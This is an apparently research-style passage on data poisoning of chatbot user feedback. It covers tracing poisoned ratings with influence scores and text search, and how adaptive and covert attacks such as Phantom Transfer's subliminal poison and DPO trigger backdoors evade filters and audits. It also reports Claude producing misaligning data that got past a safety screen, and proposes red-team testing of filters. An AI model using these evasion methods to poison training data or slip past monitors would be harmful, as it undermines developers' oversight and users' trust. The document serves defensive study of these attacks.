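Kowal and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, each half harmless examples and half bad ones, such as dangerous medical advice or insecure code. They ranked the examples, removed those with the highest scores, retrained the model and had a language model rate how malicious the retrained model was. This reduced malice substantially in every case, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions. Training only on the top 10–20% could produce a more malicious model than training on the full set.

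A shortcut skips the gradients and measures how strongly each training example activates the concept. It processed 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with about 20 minutes for the full method, and in some tests it worked nearly as well. It failed when the bad examples were on a different subject from the trait, for example, when wrong answers to school maths problems made a model malicious.

This approach is attractive for user feedback because a developer can define a broad trait without collecting trusted labels on every topic. It would suit a trait like GPT-4o's flattery, for which researchers already have a concept direction. A false claim about one small company is much less likely to have its own direction. However, these experiments used ordinary training examples, and nobody seems to have tried the method on ratings.

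### How well scores predict the effect of removal

A high influence score is a prediction that the model would behave differently without the label. Testing this on a large model is expensive because the model must be retrained many times, as even two runs on identical data give slightly different models. To measure the effects of removing 50 examples, one at a time, *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 training runs of a small GPT-2 model: one with all the data and 50 with an example missing, each repeated with 50 random seeds.

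Influence scores are likely to contain errors. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that the derivation assumes training has reached a true minimum, with the loss curving upwards in every direction. Developers usually stop training a neural network well before that, and its loss can be flat or even curve downwards in places. Adding a constant such as $\lambda$ makes the matrix invertible again, but the score then estimates something slightly different.

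Researchers can measure an example's influence by retraining the model from scratch without it, or by removing it while also penalising the model for departing from its earlier predictions. Influence scores correlate better with the results of the second method, according to evidence reviewed in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026).

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the most discouraging test in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They looked for the training examples that taught four open models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They selected the 2.5% of examples with the highest or lowest influence scores, deleted them or doubled their weight, and retrained the models. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes were the opposite of those predicted.

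The same thing happened with refusals of harmful requests. One 7B model had a safety score of 84.1% on a standard set of such requests. Deleting the examples that supposedly supported refusal the most lowered the score to 82.5%, but deleting random examples lowered it even further, to 80.6%.

However, the scores had picked out relevant examples. When Luo and colleagues kept the same prompts but rewrote the answers to comply with requests, the safety score fell to 41.6%, compared with 63.1% when they rewrote random examples. Influence scores can identify examples where changing the answer would affect the model a lot, even if removing the example would hardly affect it. Deleting the highest-scoring labels may therefore not fix a model. Flipping a label is closer to rewriting an answer, but Yeh and Li found that flipping disputed labels usually produced a worse model than removing them.

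Deletion may have had a stronger effect for Kowal and colleagues because more of their training data taught the behaviour and the behaviour was more distinctive. Their bad examples made up half of each dataset and were the only source of the malice. A model can learn to decline to answer from thousands of unremarkable examples, or may already do so before fine-tuning, so deleting 2.5% of the data leaves many other sources of the behaviour. A coordinated campaign to plant one false claim is probably more like the malice case, while a drift towards flattery is more like declining to answer.

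### Simple text search as a rival

Developers can look for the source of a bad answer with much less computation by searching the training data for similar text. The standard tool is BM25, a search engine formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. In several recent tests, it did about as well as influence functions, and sometimes better.

Sindlinger and colleagues trained small GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion word-pieces, then trained them again without any sentence that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, to confirm which abilities came from the removed sentences. They then checked whether those sentences got the highest influence scores. For one pattern ("there are few cars"), up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained it. For reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30%, while BM25 reached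 100%. BM25 did as well as the best influence method on one other pattern and worse on the remaining two.

Every method had trouble tracing facts. At best, 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, and in models trained on Wikipedia most of the top sentences mentioned only one. BM25 did even worse in this comparison, partly because it couldn't distinguish sentences about the right answer from sentences that supported it.

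In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model made-up facts so that they knew exactly which documents were responsible. BM25, a text search method, found those documents far more reliably than the standard influence methods did, partly because each made-up fact had distinctive words.

The same study also improved the influence methods. The usual loss gives almost no gradient to a word the model already predicts with confidence, even if that word is the planted fact. The researchers used a different loss that removes this effect and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document. The share of responsible documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. On a separate benchmark of real facts, deleting the top-ranked documents and retraining also had a larger effect on accuracy with the new loss, rising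 from 8% to 40% for one method. So the poor record of influence functions is partly due to choices that researchers can change.

Text search ignores the labels in user feedback, as do other checks that look only at the text. But it could narrow millions of ratings down to a few hundred on the right topic. The developer would then need the labels, a judge model or influence scores to separate the ratings that supported the false claim from those that opposed it. Running the search first also greatly reduces the compute needed to calculate influence.

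### Why many small contributions are harder to trace

In the worked case, one label stood out because it was alone, but the poisoned labels in a campaign are not alone. The obscure question from earlier sections has 50 poisoned labels and six honest ones, and a reward model that fits them fully gives the false answer a probability of 89%. A trusted example that supports the true answer then has a loss of 2.23. The benefit of removing one poisoned label depends on how many others remain.

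| Poisoned labels present | Probability of the false answer | Cut in trusted loss from removing one of them |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 89% | 0.018 |
| 10 | 63% | 0.065 |
| 1 | 14% | 0.154 |

Removing any one of the 50 labels barely changes the loss, because the model learns the same thing from the other 49. Random variation between training runs could easily hide an effect of 0.018. The 50 individual predictions add up to a cut of only 0.89, but removing all 50 labels would cut the loss by the full 2.23.

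*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) addresses this by adding a term for each pair of examples. For classifiers, it proves that two similar examples are redundant when their labels agree and complementary when their labels differ. But the method can only score a group it is given, and there are far too many possible groups to score them all.

Labels the model has learned well also have small gradients. Each of the 50 poisoned labels has a gradient of size 0.11, compared with 0.89 for each of the six honest labels. The trusted example still gives the influence scores the right sign here, but the poisoned labels' scores are small compared with those of the honest labels.

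Yu and colleagues tested how repetition affects tracing by varying the number of documents that taught each made-up fact and recording the share of those documents that influence methods could find. With one document per fact, a method called TRAK found about 90% and another called EK-FAC found 70%. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, TRAK found less than 10% and EK-FAC 45%. An attacker who spreads a claim over many accounts and phrasings therefore makes tracing harder, even if the aim was only to avoid the account checks.

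Pooling the scores of labels that other evidence has already linked can recover some of the signal. Suppose poisoned labels score a fifth of a standard deviation higher than honest ones on average. That difference is too small to identify a single poisoned label, but the average over a group of 200 would be 2.8 standard errors above normal. Only about 23 in 10,000 honest groups of that size would score as high by chance. This assumes that errors in the scores are independent, which is optimistic for labels on the same topic. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) stresses that a group's total can hide a lot of variation among its members. A high total might therefore come from a handful of labels.

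### Why someone has to notice the behaviour first

The formula requires $f$, so the developer has to specify what went wrong before looking for the labels responsible. If the trusted set doesn't cover the attacker's topic, the tracing fails without any warning. For example, a poisoned rating about the S&P 500 and a trusted example about cover letters affect largely different parameters, so the dot product of their gradients is near zero. The rating's score is then also near zero, however much damage it does elsewhere.

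The developer can turn a report of a bad answer into trusted examples. If the chatbot keeps recommending a little-known accounting program, staff can write several differently worded questions about accounting software and label a balanced answer as better than one that pushes the program. Varying the wording reduces the risk of tracing incidental details, like the restaurants in the example about revenge.

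Before any tracing, the developer can use these pairs to check quickly whether the reward model already prefers the balanced answers. If it does, user ratings are probably not the cause, and the developer should look at the other reward signals, the web text or the chatbot's standing instructions. Training one reward model with the recent feedback and one without it would show more directly whether the feedback is the cause. Sindlinger and colleagues similarly confirmed the source of each ability before they tested any scores.

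To look for unreported attacks, a developer needs trusted examples prepared in advance. Fifty examples per topic were enough for the two biases that Min, Lee and colleagues studied. If that is enough for other topics, covering 100 sensitive topics would take 5,000 labels, or about 170 hours at two minutes each, and covering 5,000 topics would take more than 8,000 hours. A developer could reasonably start with topics where someone has a motive to interfere, such as elections, medicines, investments and competing products, but attacks on obscure topics would still go unnoticed.

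The people who label the trusted set also need to be right. If the trusted example in the ten-label case were wrong and agreed with the flipped label, the nine honest labels would each score +1.0 and appear harmful, while the flipped one would score −9 and appear extremely helpful. On specialist topics, the trusted labels should therefore come from experts, preferably more than one.

Even with a good trusted set, a high score is weak grounds for acting against a user. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken attributions could lead to unwarranted blame, and *Groups Don't Move as One* cautions against treating the estimates as definitive evidence about individual examples. A high score is enough reason to have someone read the conversation, or to leave the label out of a trial run to see whether the behaviour changes. Suspending an account would need separate evidence that its owner meant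 to mislead the model.

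## Whether adaptive attackers can evade the filters

Most of the detection rates in the earlier sections come from tests in which researchers flipped some labels or planted some odd examples, without trying to evade the filter, and counted how many it caught. An *adaptive attacker* knows or learns how the filter works and tailors the poisoned feedback to evade it, so the same filter may catch far less.

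The argument for expecting this has four steps:

1. A filter flags departures from honest data. It can't detect intent, only an unusual text, label, account or effect on the model.
2. Honest data varies a lot, and a useful filter has to let most of it through.
3. An attacker who knows the filter can therefore choose poisoned feedback that looks enough like honest feedback to pass.
4. Feedback that passes can still change the model.

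If this is right, a filter's security depends on how much harm an attacker can do with feedback that passes, and how hard that feedback is to produce, so a high detection rate against crude attacks is weak evidence of security. Suppose 900 honest diners give a restaurant 3.5 stars on average, and 100 friends of the owner each give it five. The average rises to 3.65. Many honest diners also give five stars, so no single rating looks suspicious. But the friends can't raise the average further without more accounts, because five is the maximum.

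It is unclear whether an attacker can control enough of the data to make it look honest, and whether data that looks honest can do much damage. The answers probably depend on the attacker's aim. To teach a chatbot that cooked rice keeps for two weeks, an attacker has to reward an answer that says so, and anyone who knows better can see that the label is wrong. But teaching it to favor one country doesn't require rewarding any false statements.

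### Data sanitisation before chatbots

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested the argument in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. They used much simpler models, linear classifiers for tasks such as separating spam from ordinary email. The attacker could add poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data. The defender then sanitised the data by removing the most anomalous 5% of each class, and trained on the rest.

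The team tried five filters. Two measured how far an example lay from the average of its class. The other three used its training loss, its distance from its nearest neighbours, and how well it fitted the main patterns in the data, respectively. None of the older attacks the team tested got past these filters. The team then designed attacks to evade them, and counted an attack as successful only if it did serious damage whichever filter the defender used.

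| Task | Error without an attack | Error after the attack and filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Spam or ordinary email | 3% | 24% |
| Positive or negative film review | 12% | 29% |
| Picture of a dog or a fish | 1% | 8% |
| Handwritten 1 or 7 | 0.7% | Little change |

Some filters look for isolated examples, so an attacker can evade them with poisoned examples that resemble each other. Others compare each example with an average that a few poisoned examples can hardly move, so the attacker has to find the most harmful example within the permitted distance of that average. Hardly any harmful examples fell within that distance for the handwritten digits, but plenty did for email and film reviews. Koh and colleagues suspect the text datasets were easier to attack because they have more dimensions and their classes are harder to separate. Chat feedback is probably closer to the film reviews than to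 the digits in both respects.

They also doubt that a better anomaly detector would solve the problem. As in the restaurant example, even a perfect model of honest data can't stop an attacker from shifting an average with individually plausible examples.

These results may not apply directly to a rating button, for two reasons. First, the attacker knew the clean data, the test data and the training procedure. When the defender used a different training method from the one the attacker expected, the attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the filter based on training loss greatly reduced the damage, so keeping some details secret helped. Second, the attacker could write the examples. An attacker who could only flip labels did much less damage, and Koh and colleagues conclude that a high-impact attack on filtered data seems to require control over the content. A chatbot user has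 an intermediate level of control, choosing the prompt and the label but not the answer. However, these attacks tried to raise the overall error rate, and changing the answer to one question is much easier.

A filter's threshold can determine whether an attack succeeds. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) considers attackers who know the filter and want to steer a simple classifier to particular parameters. It proves that, under certain conditions, a strict enough threshold makes those parameters unreachable however many examples the attacker submits. With a looser threshold, the attacker can get as close to them as desired. But a stricter threshold also removes more honest data.

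An attacker can also distort the filter itself if it is fitted to poisoned data. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), an attacker did this to a filter fitted to data that was 30% poisoned, and the error on handwritten digits rose to 40%. With a filter fitted to clean data, the error could not have risen above about 7%. A feedback filter should therefore learn what normal feedback looks like from trusted data rather than from recent user submissions.

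### Covert poison in language models

*Phantom Transfer* provides the strongest evidence for the argument in language models. Draganov and colleagues tried to make models favour Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. They gave a model a hidden instruction to love the target, had it write short answers to everyday requests, and discarded any answer in which a judge model detected the sentiment. They then trained other models on the remaining answers and asked each one to name its favourite person, country or religion, using 50 versions of the question. Models trained on clean data almost never named the target, but many trained on the poisoned data named it more than half the time.

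The attack builds on *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's text even though the text has nothing to do with that trait. For example, a model can come to like owls after training on strings of numbers written by a model that likes owls. In the earlier experiments, this mostly failed when the two models came from different families, but Phantom Transfer worked when Google's Gemma wrote the text and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 trained on it. Draganov and colleagues aren't sure why, but they guess that all models learn similar associations between small habits of wording and particular people or places.

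The first experiment checked that the filters worked on known attacks. One filter compared word frequencies with those in a reference dataset, and another used GPT-5.1-mini as a judge. Each had a basic version and an informed version. The informed word-frequency filter had a clean copy of the same data for comparison, and the informed judge had a full description of the attack.

| Data | Flagged by word counts | Flagged by the judge |
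|---|---|---|
| Crude backdoor with an odd trigger word | 100% | 100% |
| Covert poison, basic filter | 4–5% | 0.1–1.2% |
| Covert poison, informed filter | 4–5% | 1.4–5.8% |
| Clean answers, basic filter | 3.6% | 7.8% |

The filters flagged covert poison about as often as clean answers, or less often, so flags were almost useless for detecting it. The informed judge did catch a few traces, such as a party checklist that included "bin liners", which an American would call trash bags.

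These detection rates may understate how much a filter can catch. The attacker had already used GPT-5.1-mini to discard suspicious answers, so it isn't surprising that the same model found little in the rest. A stronger judge might catch more. The rates also count every answer in the dataset as poisoned, including "Madrid" as the capital of Spain. A clean model would give the same answer, and no sensible filter would flag it.

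The model's behavior after filtering is a more useful measure, so the next table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after training on the filtered data.

| Target | 10% removed at random | Informed judge | Every answer rewritten | Classifier trained on the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
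| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

Having another model rewrite every answer helped more than any other general defence, but it didn't stop the attack reliably. Rewriting lowered the average from 60% to 33% here and from 57% to 39% for the full GPT-4.1, so Draganov and colleagues seem too harsh in calling the reductions marginal. The apparent increase for the United Kingdom may be chance, because each figure comes from only 50 questions.

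The classifier was trained on 2,000 examples of clean answers and 2,000 of the poison for each target, an advantage no real defender would have. It still identified the source of an answer only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It stopped the attack for Stalin but not for the other three targets. Against four outlier checks, including the activation clustering, spectral signatures and isolation forest described earlier, the attack still worked between 30% and 82% of the time.

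In another experiment, Draganov and colleagues produced a second set of answers by adjusting a model's internal numbers instead of giving it an instruction. These answers praised the target openly, and nobody filtered them. Yet in most settings, models trained on them named the target or something similar less than 20% of the time, which the team says it finds confusing. The comparison is imperfect because different models wrote the two sets, but it suggests that a developer can't judge how harmful an example is by how suspicious it looks.

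The attack's effect also varied between models. On three others, 6%, 74% and 96% of answers named Reagan, so an attacker who can't test the developer's own model wouldn't know which result to expect.

Two other studies suggest that screening can fail. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues found in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* that GPT models remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on poisoned data even with moderation systems in place. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that they had told Claude to write data that would misalign a small research model. Claude got such data past a safety screen after enough attempts.

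Training a test model on each batch alone isn't a safe alternative, because the poison that Clarke and colleagues studied worked only when mixed with clean data.

### Audits of the finished model

Draganov and colleagues also tried to detect the attack after training. In their simplest audit, they asked the model direct questions, such as what its favourite thing was, and used GPT-5 to judge whether something seemed off. GPT-5 flagged a model trained to express love for Reagan in 100% of evaluations and a clean model in 30%. Having the model complete sentences such as "My loyalty is to" gave mixed results. Petri, an automated tool that uses one model to question another, barely distinguished the poisoned model from the clean one.

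A false-positive rate of 30% would make a filter that checks 100,000 ratings useless, but it is much less of a problem in an audit, because the developer is checking only one model and can repeat the evaluation. If the evaluations were independent, a clean model would look suspicious five times in a row only 0.2% of the time. The developer can also compare the new model with the previous one.

The audits did much worse when the fondness was conditional. In this version of the attack, half of the training data was poisoned, and the model favoured Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentioned Reagan. Direct questions seldom touched on the trigger, so they seldom revealed anything. (The attack had limits too. The team had much less success in making a mention of Catholicism trigger a fondness for Reagan.)

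An auditor would probably see something similar after a feedback campaign about one product. The chatbot would behave normally until someone asked about that kind of product, and general questions about its loyalties would be unlikely to bring the product up.

### Poisoned preference labels

Phantom Transfer used ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The closest study on preference labels is *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025). It flipped some of the labels in 42,537 preference pairs about harmlessness from Anthropic's public data, then trained three 7B models on the pairs with DPO.

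In their best-known result, Pathmanathan and colleagues planted a backdoor by poisoning 0.5% of the data, or about 212 pairs. The attacker chose the pairs with the most influence on the model, flipped their labels, and added a trigger to their prompts. On Llama 2, this did about as much damage as flipping 4% of the pairs at random, and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers at 3.4 out of 5 in both cases. Without a trigger, the attacker had to flip about 25% of the labels even when choosing the most influential pairs, which they call impractical in the real world.

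The smaller figure therefore has limited relevance to attacks through a rating button. A user can put a trigger in a prompt, but the harmful behaviour would then appear only for people who typed the trigger. A user also can't search the whole dataset for the most influential pairs and flip their labels, as an insider could. The most influential pairs for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for the other two models, so an outsider would struggle to identify the right pairs for a private model.

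The same study tested several ways of finding the flipped pairs, with 5% of the data poisoned. Neither spectral signatures nor gradient clustering separated them from the rest. Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest loss missed most of the flipped pairs, while removing the 10% with the lowest loss caught about 60% of those the attacker chose for their influence but did badly on those chosen at random.

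The last filter's 60% detection rate implies a false-positive rate of only about 7%, and about three in ten of the pairs it discarded were poisoned. But the filter would leave poisoned pairs equal to 2% of the original data, four times the amount that was enough for the backdoor. The remaining poisoned pairs may be less harmful than the ones it removed.

The attackers chose the poisoned pairs to do the most damage, not to avoid detection, and most of the detectors still missed them. The study therefore provides better evidence about how poorly detectors developed for image classifiers work on preference data than about adaptive attackers.

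### How far the results reach user feedback

The attacker in *Phantom Transfer* had far more control than a chatbot user has. The attacker had a biased model write all the answers, and the poison lay in their wording. Chatbot users give feedback on answers written by the developer's own model. A user could reward answers that happened to lean slightly toward a chosen sentiment, but there seems to be no published test of whether ratings alone can transmit a hidden sentiment this way.

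The amount of poison also differs greatly. Most of the datasets were entirely poisoned, and the attack's strength depended on the poisoned share. To match the 40% share in the team's smaller tests, an attacker would have to supply 400,000 of the million examples in Meta's hearts dataset, which would take 80,000 accounts if each were capped at five labels. Draganov and colleagues also say they didn't test reinforcement learning, or whether human reviewers would notice patterns that the filters missed.

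The experiments by Hillel and colleagues have the opposite limitation. Their attacker had only a user's powers, but they report no tests of a filter in the main text or appendices. They say commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate. Their prompts also look contrived. In the published examples about false facts, the prompt contains the false claim word for word and instructions for when to repeat it. A judge model that checks whether a prompt dictates its own answer would presumably catch most of these, but it would also flag some honest role-play and word games.

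The missing experiment would combine the two approaches. The attackers could only write prompts and rate the answers from the developer's model, but they would know which checks the developer runs on content, labels and accounts. The researchers would mix the poisoned ratings with real users' feedback, apply the checks, train the model and measure the effect on its open-ended answers. They would also record how many accounts the attack needed and how much honest feedback the filters removed.

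Whether an attacker can evade the filters probably depends on what the attacker wants the model to say. A model rarely states an invented fact unprompted, so the attacker has to draw it out with a prompt that a filter could detect. But if the model already recommends a certain product some of the time, the attacker can ask an ordinary question. The text of the conversation is then normal, and only the pattern of ratings could reveal the campaign.

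### Account checks and influence scores

Evasion of account checks has been tested, but on other platforms. As described earlier, most vote riggers in simulations of Chatbot Arena escaped the likelihood test by mixing in ordinary votes. But adding ordinary activity hardly helped fake accounts escape FRAUDAR. Whether attackers could evade such checks on chatbots is still conjecture, as is the idea that AI agents could run realistic accounts for months.

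Even an attacker who knows the threshold must add ratings slowly to avoid detection. In the earlier example with evenly spread ratings, each topic received 800 ratings a month, give or take 28. An alarm set at three standard deviations, or 84 extra ratings, would usually miss a campaign that added 28 a month, but that campaign would need about seven months to reach 200 ratings. Over a full year it would add 336 ratings to a normal total of 9,600, give or take 98, and a three-standard-deviation alarm on the yearly total would more likely than not detect it. Ratings on real topics fluctuate more than this, so the limits on an attacker would be looser.

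Influence scores should in principle be harder to evade than the other checks. A content filter detects signs that tend to accompany harm, and an attacker can remove those signs while keeping the harm. An influence score estimates how much a label contributes to the bad behaviour, so a label with no influence is useless to the attacker. In practice, the estimates are inaccurate enough that some attacks could evade them, especially when a claim appears in many wordings. There seems to be no published test in which an attacker tries to lower the influence scores of poisoned ratings.

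The behaviour someone reports may also look nothing like the data that caused it. In *emergent misalignment*, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more broadly. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may give harmful answers to unrelated questions. A text search starting from such an answer would be unlikely to find the code. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) investigates whether gradients can still link the answer to the code.

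### What filters still achieve

The evidence supports fairly well the usual reply that most attackers aren't this capable. Simple filters caught every example of the crude backdoor in *Phantom Transfer*, and the five filters in the 2018 experiments stopped every older attack that the team tried. Draganov and colleagues accept that simple measures may still prevent other attacks. A developer without any filter would be exposed even to attacks that take little time or skill.

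Learning to evade a private filter is also harder than these experiments suggest. The version of Claude in the Anthropic study could practise against the filter. Someone who rates a chatbot's answers doesn't learn which ratings the company discarded, and may have to wait weeks for a new model before seeing whether anything changed. Companies can preserve this advantage by not telling users when a filter rejects their feedback. The advantage is smaller if the filter relies on a publicly available judge model, because an attacker can practise against the same model.

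Suppose an attacker needs 200 poisoned labels in the training set, each account may submit five, and rejected labels count towards that limit. The attacker then needs at least 40 accounts, and more if the filter rejects any of the labels.

| Attack | Share the filter catches | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any attack, no filter | 0% | 40 |
| Crude attack | 90% | 400 |
| Covert attack | 6% | 43 |

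The 6% is roughly the informed judge's best result on covert poison, and nobody knows whether poisoned ratings could get past the filter as easily. If they could, the attacker would need only three more accounts than without the filter, and the cap would provide nearly all of the protection.

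## Testing the filters and limiting what gets through

A developer can find out how much poisoned feedback its filters miss by adding some to a copy of real feedback, running the filters, and training a model on whatever passes. The copy includes the pseudonyms, times and other records that the filters need, and the developer never releases the resulting model to users.

### A test with planted poison

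1. Testers act as attackers with ordinary accounts. They write prompts and rate the answers of the developer's own model, in several campaigns with different aims. One might promote a false claim, and another might try to make the model recommend a certain product more often. The testers keep a list of the planted ratings, which the people who build the filters can't see.
2. The developer trains a model on all the feedback, without filtering, to confirm that the attack works.
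3. The developer sets each filter's threshold so that it flags a fixed share of honest ratings, such as 1%, and records the share of planted ratings it flags. Without a fixed false-positive rate, a filter could reach 100% detection by flagging everything.
4. The developer retrains the model on the feedback that passes.
5. Testers measure how often the retrained model shows the planted behaviour, in open-ended answers as well as multiple choice, and check its general quality.

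An attack that fails without a filter can't show whether the filter works. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested a filter for image-caption data against 19 attacks. One succeeded only 0.02% of the time before any filtering, so they treated it as a control and didn't count it as a success for the filter.

Setting the filter's threshold requires a sample of honest ratings, but real feedback may already contain some poison. This hardly matters at a false-positive rate of 5%. If 0.1% of the ratings are poisoned and the filter catches 80% of them, it will flag 5.08% of the sample instead of 5%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the same poison would nearly double the number of flags, so a strict threshold needs a sample that people have checked.

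Tests should also plant a realistic amount of poison. For one attack, the filter that Li and colleagues built worked well when 20% of the data was poisoned, but it missed the poison at all four rates they tried below 5%. A check for linked accounts could likewise catch a group of 4,000 accounts but miss a group of 40.

A few extra training runs make the result much easier to interpret.

| Training data | Purpose of the run |
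|---|---|
| Real feedback, nothing planted | Shows the model's normal behaviour |
| Planted ratings included, no filter | Shows the attack's full effect |
| Feedback that passes the filter | Shows the effect that survives |
| Same number of ratings removed at random | Shows whether it matters which ratings the filter picks |
| All planted ratings removed using the list | Shows the best result a filter could achieve |

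*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), a study of attacks that teach a model to refuse certain requests, shows why it is useful to compare a filter with random removal. It reports that dropping the half of the training examples with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison. Dropping half at random would have removed about 50%.

The last step needs many answers if the attack only makes an existing behaviour more common. To detect a rise from 10% to 15% in how often a model recommends a product, testers need roughly 700 answers from each model. They should also repeat the training with different random seeds, because two runs on the same data can differ by a few percentage points.

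### Why the retrained model decides

Even though retraining is expensive, a filter's detection rate is enough on its own only when the filter catches no poison. The model trained on unfiltered data then already shows what the attack does. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of three anomaly detectors and a judge model on text in which about 2% of the examples were poisoned. The researchers set the anomaly detectors to flag 2% of the data, which a real developer wouldn't know to do. Most configurations still caught no poison, and the best had an F-score of only 0.378.

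A high detection rate is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues' filter removed 98.4% of the poison on average, along with 5.4% of the clean data, and cut the success rate to 1% or less for 13 of the 19 attacks. But against one attack, it caught 91% of the poison without reducing the success rate, which was 93.1% before filtering and 94.0% afterwards. In a separate check, the team removed only the poison that the filter had caught, and the remaining 9% was enough for the attack to work 79% of the time. When they removed all of the poison, the success rate fell to 1.55%.

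Even a filter with a very high detection rate can miss enough poisoned data for an attack to work. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026), a study of systems that recognise spoken commands, a few dozen poisoned recordings were enough to make the attack's success rate rise sharply, and removing 99% of the poison still left 54. The system's ordinary accuracy stayed at about 95% regardless, so a standard quality test wouldn't have revealed the attack.

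A low detection rate can also be misleading, because disguising an attack to evade a filter can weaken it. When Li and colleagues let an attacker who knew their filter disguise both the images and the captions, detection of one attack fell to 1%, but its success rate without any filter also fell, from 87% to 8%. Rewording the captions in two ways helped the attacker more with another attack. Detection fell to 13%, and the success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%.

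### Testers who know the filter

The covert poison in *Phantom Transfer* got past filters that caught every example of a cruder attack, so at least some of the testers should know how the filter works. Forethought suggests that the defenders first freeze their filter, and the attackers then try to beat it with gradually increasing access. The attackers might begin by adding a lot of poisoned data, then practise against the frozen filter, and finally look inside the partly trained model. Once an attack succeeds, the attackers freeze it and the defenders improve the filter until it reliably stops that attack. Then the cycle starts again.

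Forethought considers attackers far more powerful than chatbot users, so a test of feedback filters can use fewer stages. The testers might at first know only that filters exist, then learn which checks the developer runs, and finally learn the thresholds and which of their ratings passed. If they succeed only at the last stage, the developer has a good reason to keep those details from most of its staff as well as from users.

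The developer should keep some campaigns out of this cycle and use them only for the final test, because a filter that is adjusted repeatedly can end up detecting mainly the testers' habits. The most useful result to report is the smallest number of accounts and ratings that changed the model's behaviour, since an attacker has to pay for them.

### Error rates for different groups of users

An overall false-positive rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 5% of honest ratings come from specialists and speakers of a less common dialect. If the filter flags half of their ratings and 2.6% of everyone else's, the overall rate is about 5%.

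As with the samples of disputed labels, the developer should therefore measure the rate separately for each group, including new accounts and accounts on shared networks. Small samples give rough estimates. With 200 honest ratings from a group and a true rate of 5%, chance alone could produce from about 4 to 16 flags, so the measured rate could be 2% or 8%. A thousand ratings would narrow the range to about 4–6%.

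Li and colleagues warn that filtering can change the make-up of a dataset if it removes more from some sources than from others. When they ran their filter on unpoisoned data, it removed 5–10% of the examples in single-source collections but 20% of those in a mixed-source collection. User feedback is an extreme case of mixed-source data, so a filter that looks for unusual examples may well have the same problem.

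Reviewers who know the dialect or subject can check the flagged ratings. This is slower than loosening the threshold for that group, but it gives attackers no reason to imitate the group.

### What the rates mean for a million ratings

Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 ratings are poisoned, and a filter has a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It removes 800 poisoned ratings and 49,950 honest ones, so only about 1.6% of the ratings it removes are poisoned, and 200 poisoned ratings remain. At the same detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.08% for half of the removed ratings to be poisoned.

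The filter helps less when a larger share of the labels on the attacker's question is poisoned. If 2,000 honest users rated that question, the filter cuts the poisoned share from 33% to about 10%. If only six did, the filter removes 800 poisoned ratings, but the share falls only from 99.4% to about 97%.

### When two checks must agree

The developer could require two checks, such as a judge model and a check for unusual accounts, to flag a rating before removing it. If each has the same rates as before and their errors are independent, both flag 80% × 80% = 64% of the poisoned ratings and only 5% × 5% = 0.25% of the honest ones.

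| Rule for removal | Poisoned removed | Honest removed | Removals that are right | Poisoned left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% | 200 |
| Both agree, independent errors | 640 | 2,498 | 20% | 360 |
| Both agree, same users often flagged | 640 | 13,145 | 4.6% | 360 |
| Both agree, identical errors | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% | 200 |
| Either flags, independent errors | 960 | 97,403 | 1.0% | 40 |

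If the two checks made mistakes independently, removing only the ratings that both flag would raise the share of correct removals from 1.6% to 20%. But checks often make mistakes about the same people. The third row assumes that each check flags half of the ratings from the specialists and dialect speakers in the earlier example. Both checks then flag the same honest rating 1.3% of the time, five times the rate expected if their mistakes were independent. About 95% of the honest ratings they remove come from that small group, which loses a quarter of its feedback.

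The developer can test for this by running both checks on the same honest ratings and counting how many ratings both flag. In a sample of 10,000, there would be about 25 double flags if the errors were independent, and about 130 in the case shown in the third row. Li and colleagues' filter also relies on agreement between five rankings that share some of their inputs. They caution that the number of rankings that agree isn't a probability of poisoning.

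If a rating is removed only when both checks flag it, an attacker needs to evade only the weaker check. A campaign that spreads its ratings over enough accounts to escape the account check would keep all of them, however good the judge model is. Removing ratings that either check flags would force the attacker to evade both, but it would discard almost 10% of the honest data. A reasonable compromise is to delete a rating automatically only when both checks flag it, and to send it for review or reduce its weight when only one does.

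### Certified limits for simple models

Some poisoned ratings will pass any practical filter, so it helps to know the most harm they could do. A *certificate* is a mathematical proof that no attacker within stated limits can do more than a certain amount of damage. Most certificates assume that the attacker poisons the data once, before training. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) instead considers an attacker who watches the model learn and chooses each poisoned example accordingly, as a patient user of a regularly updated chatbot might.

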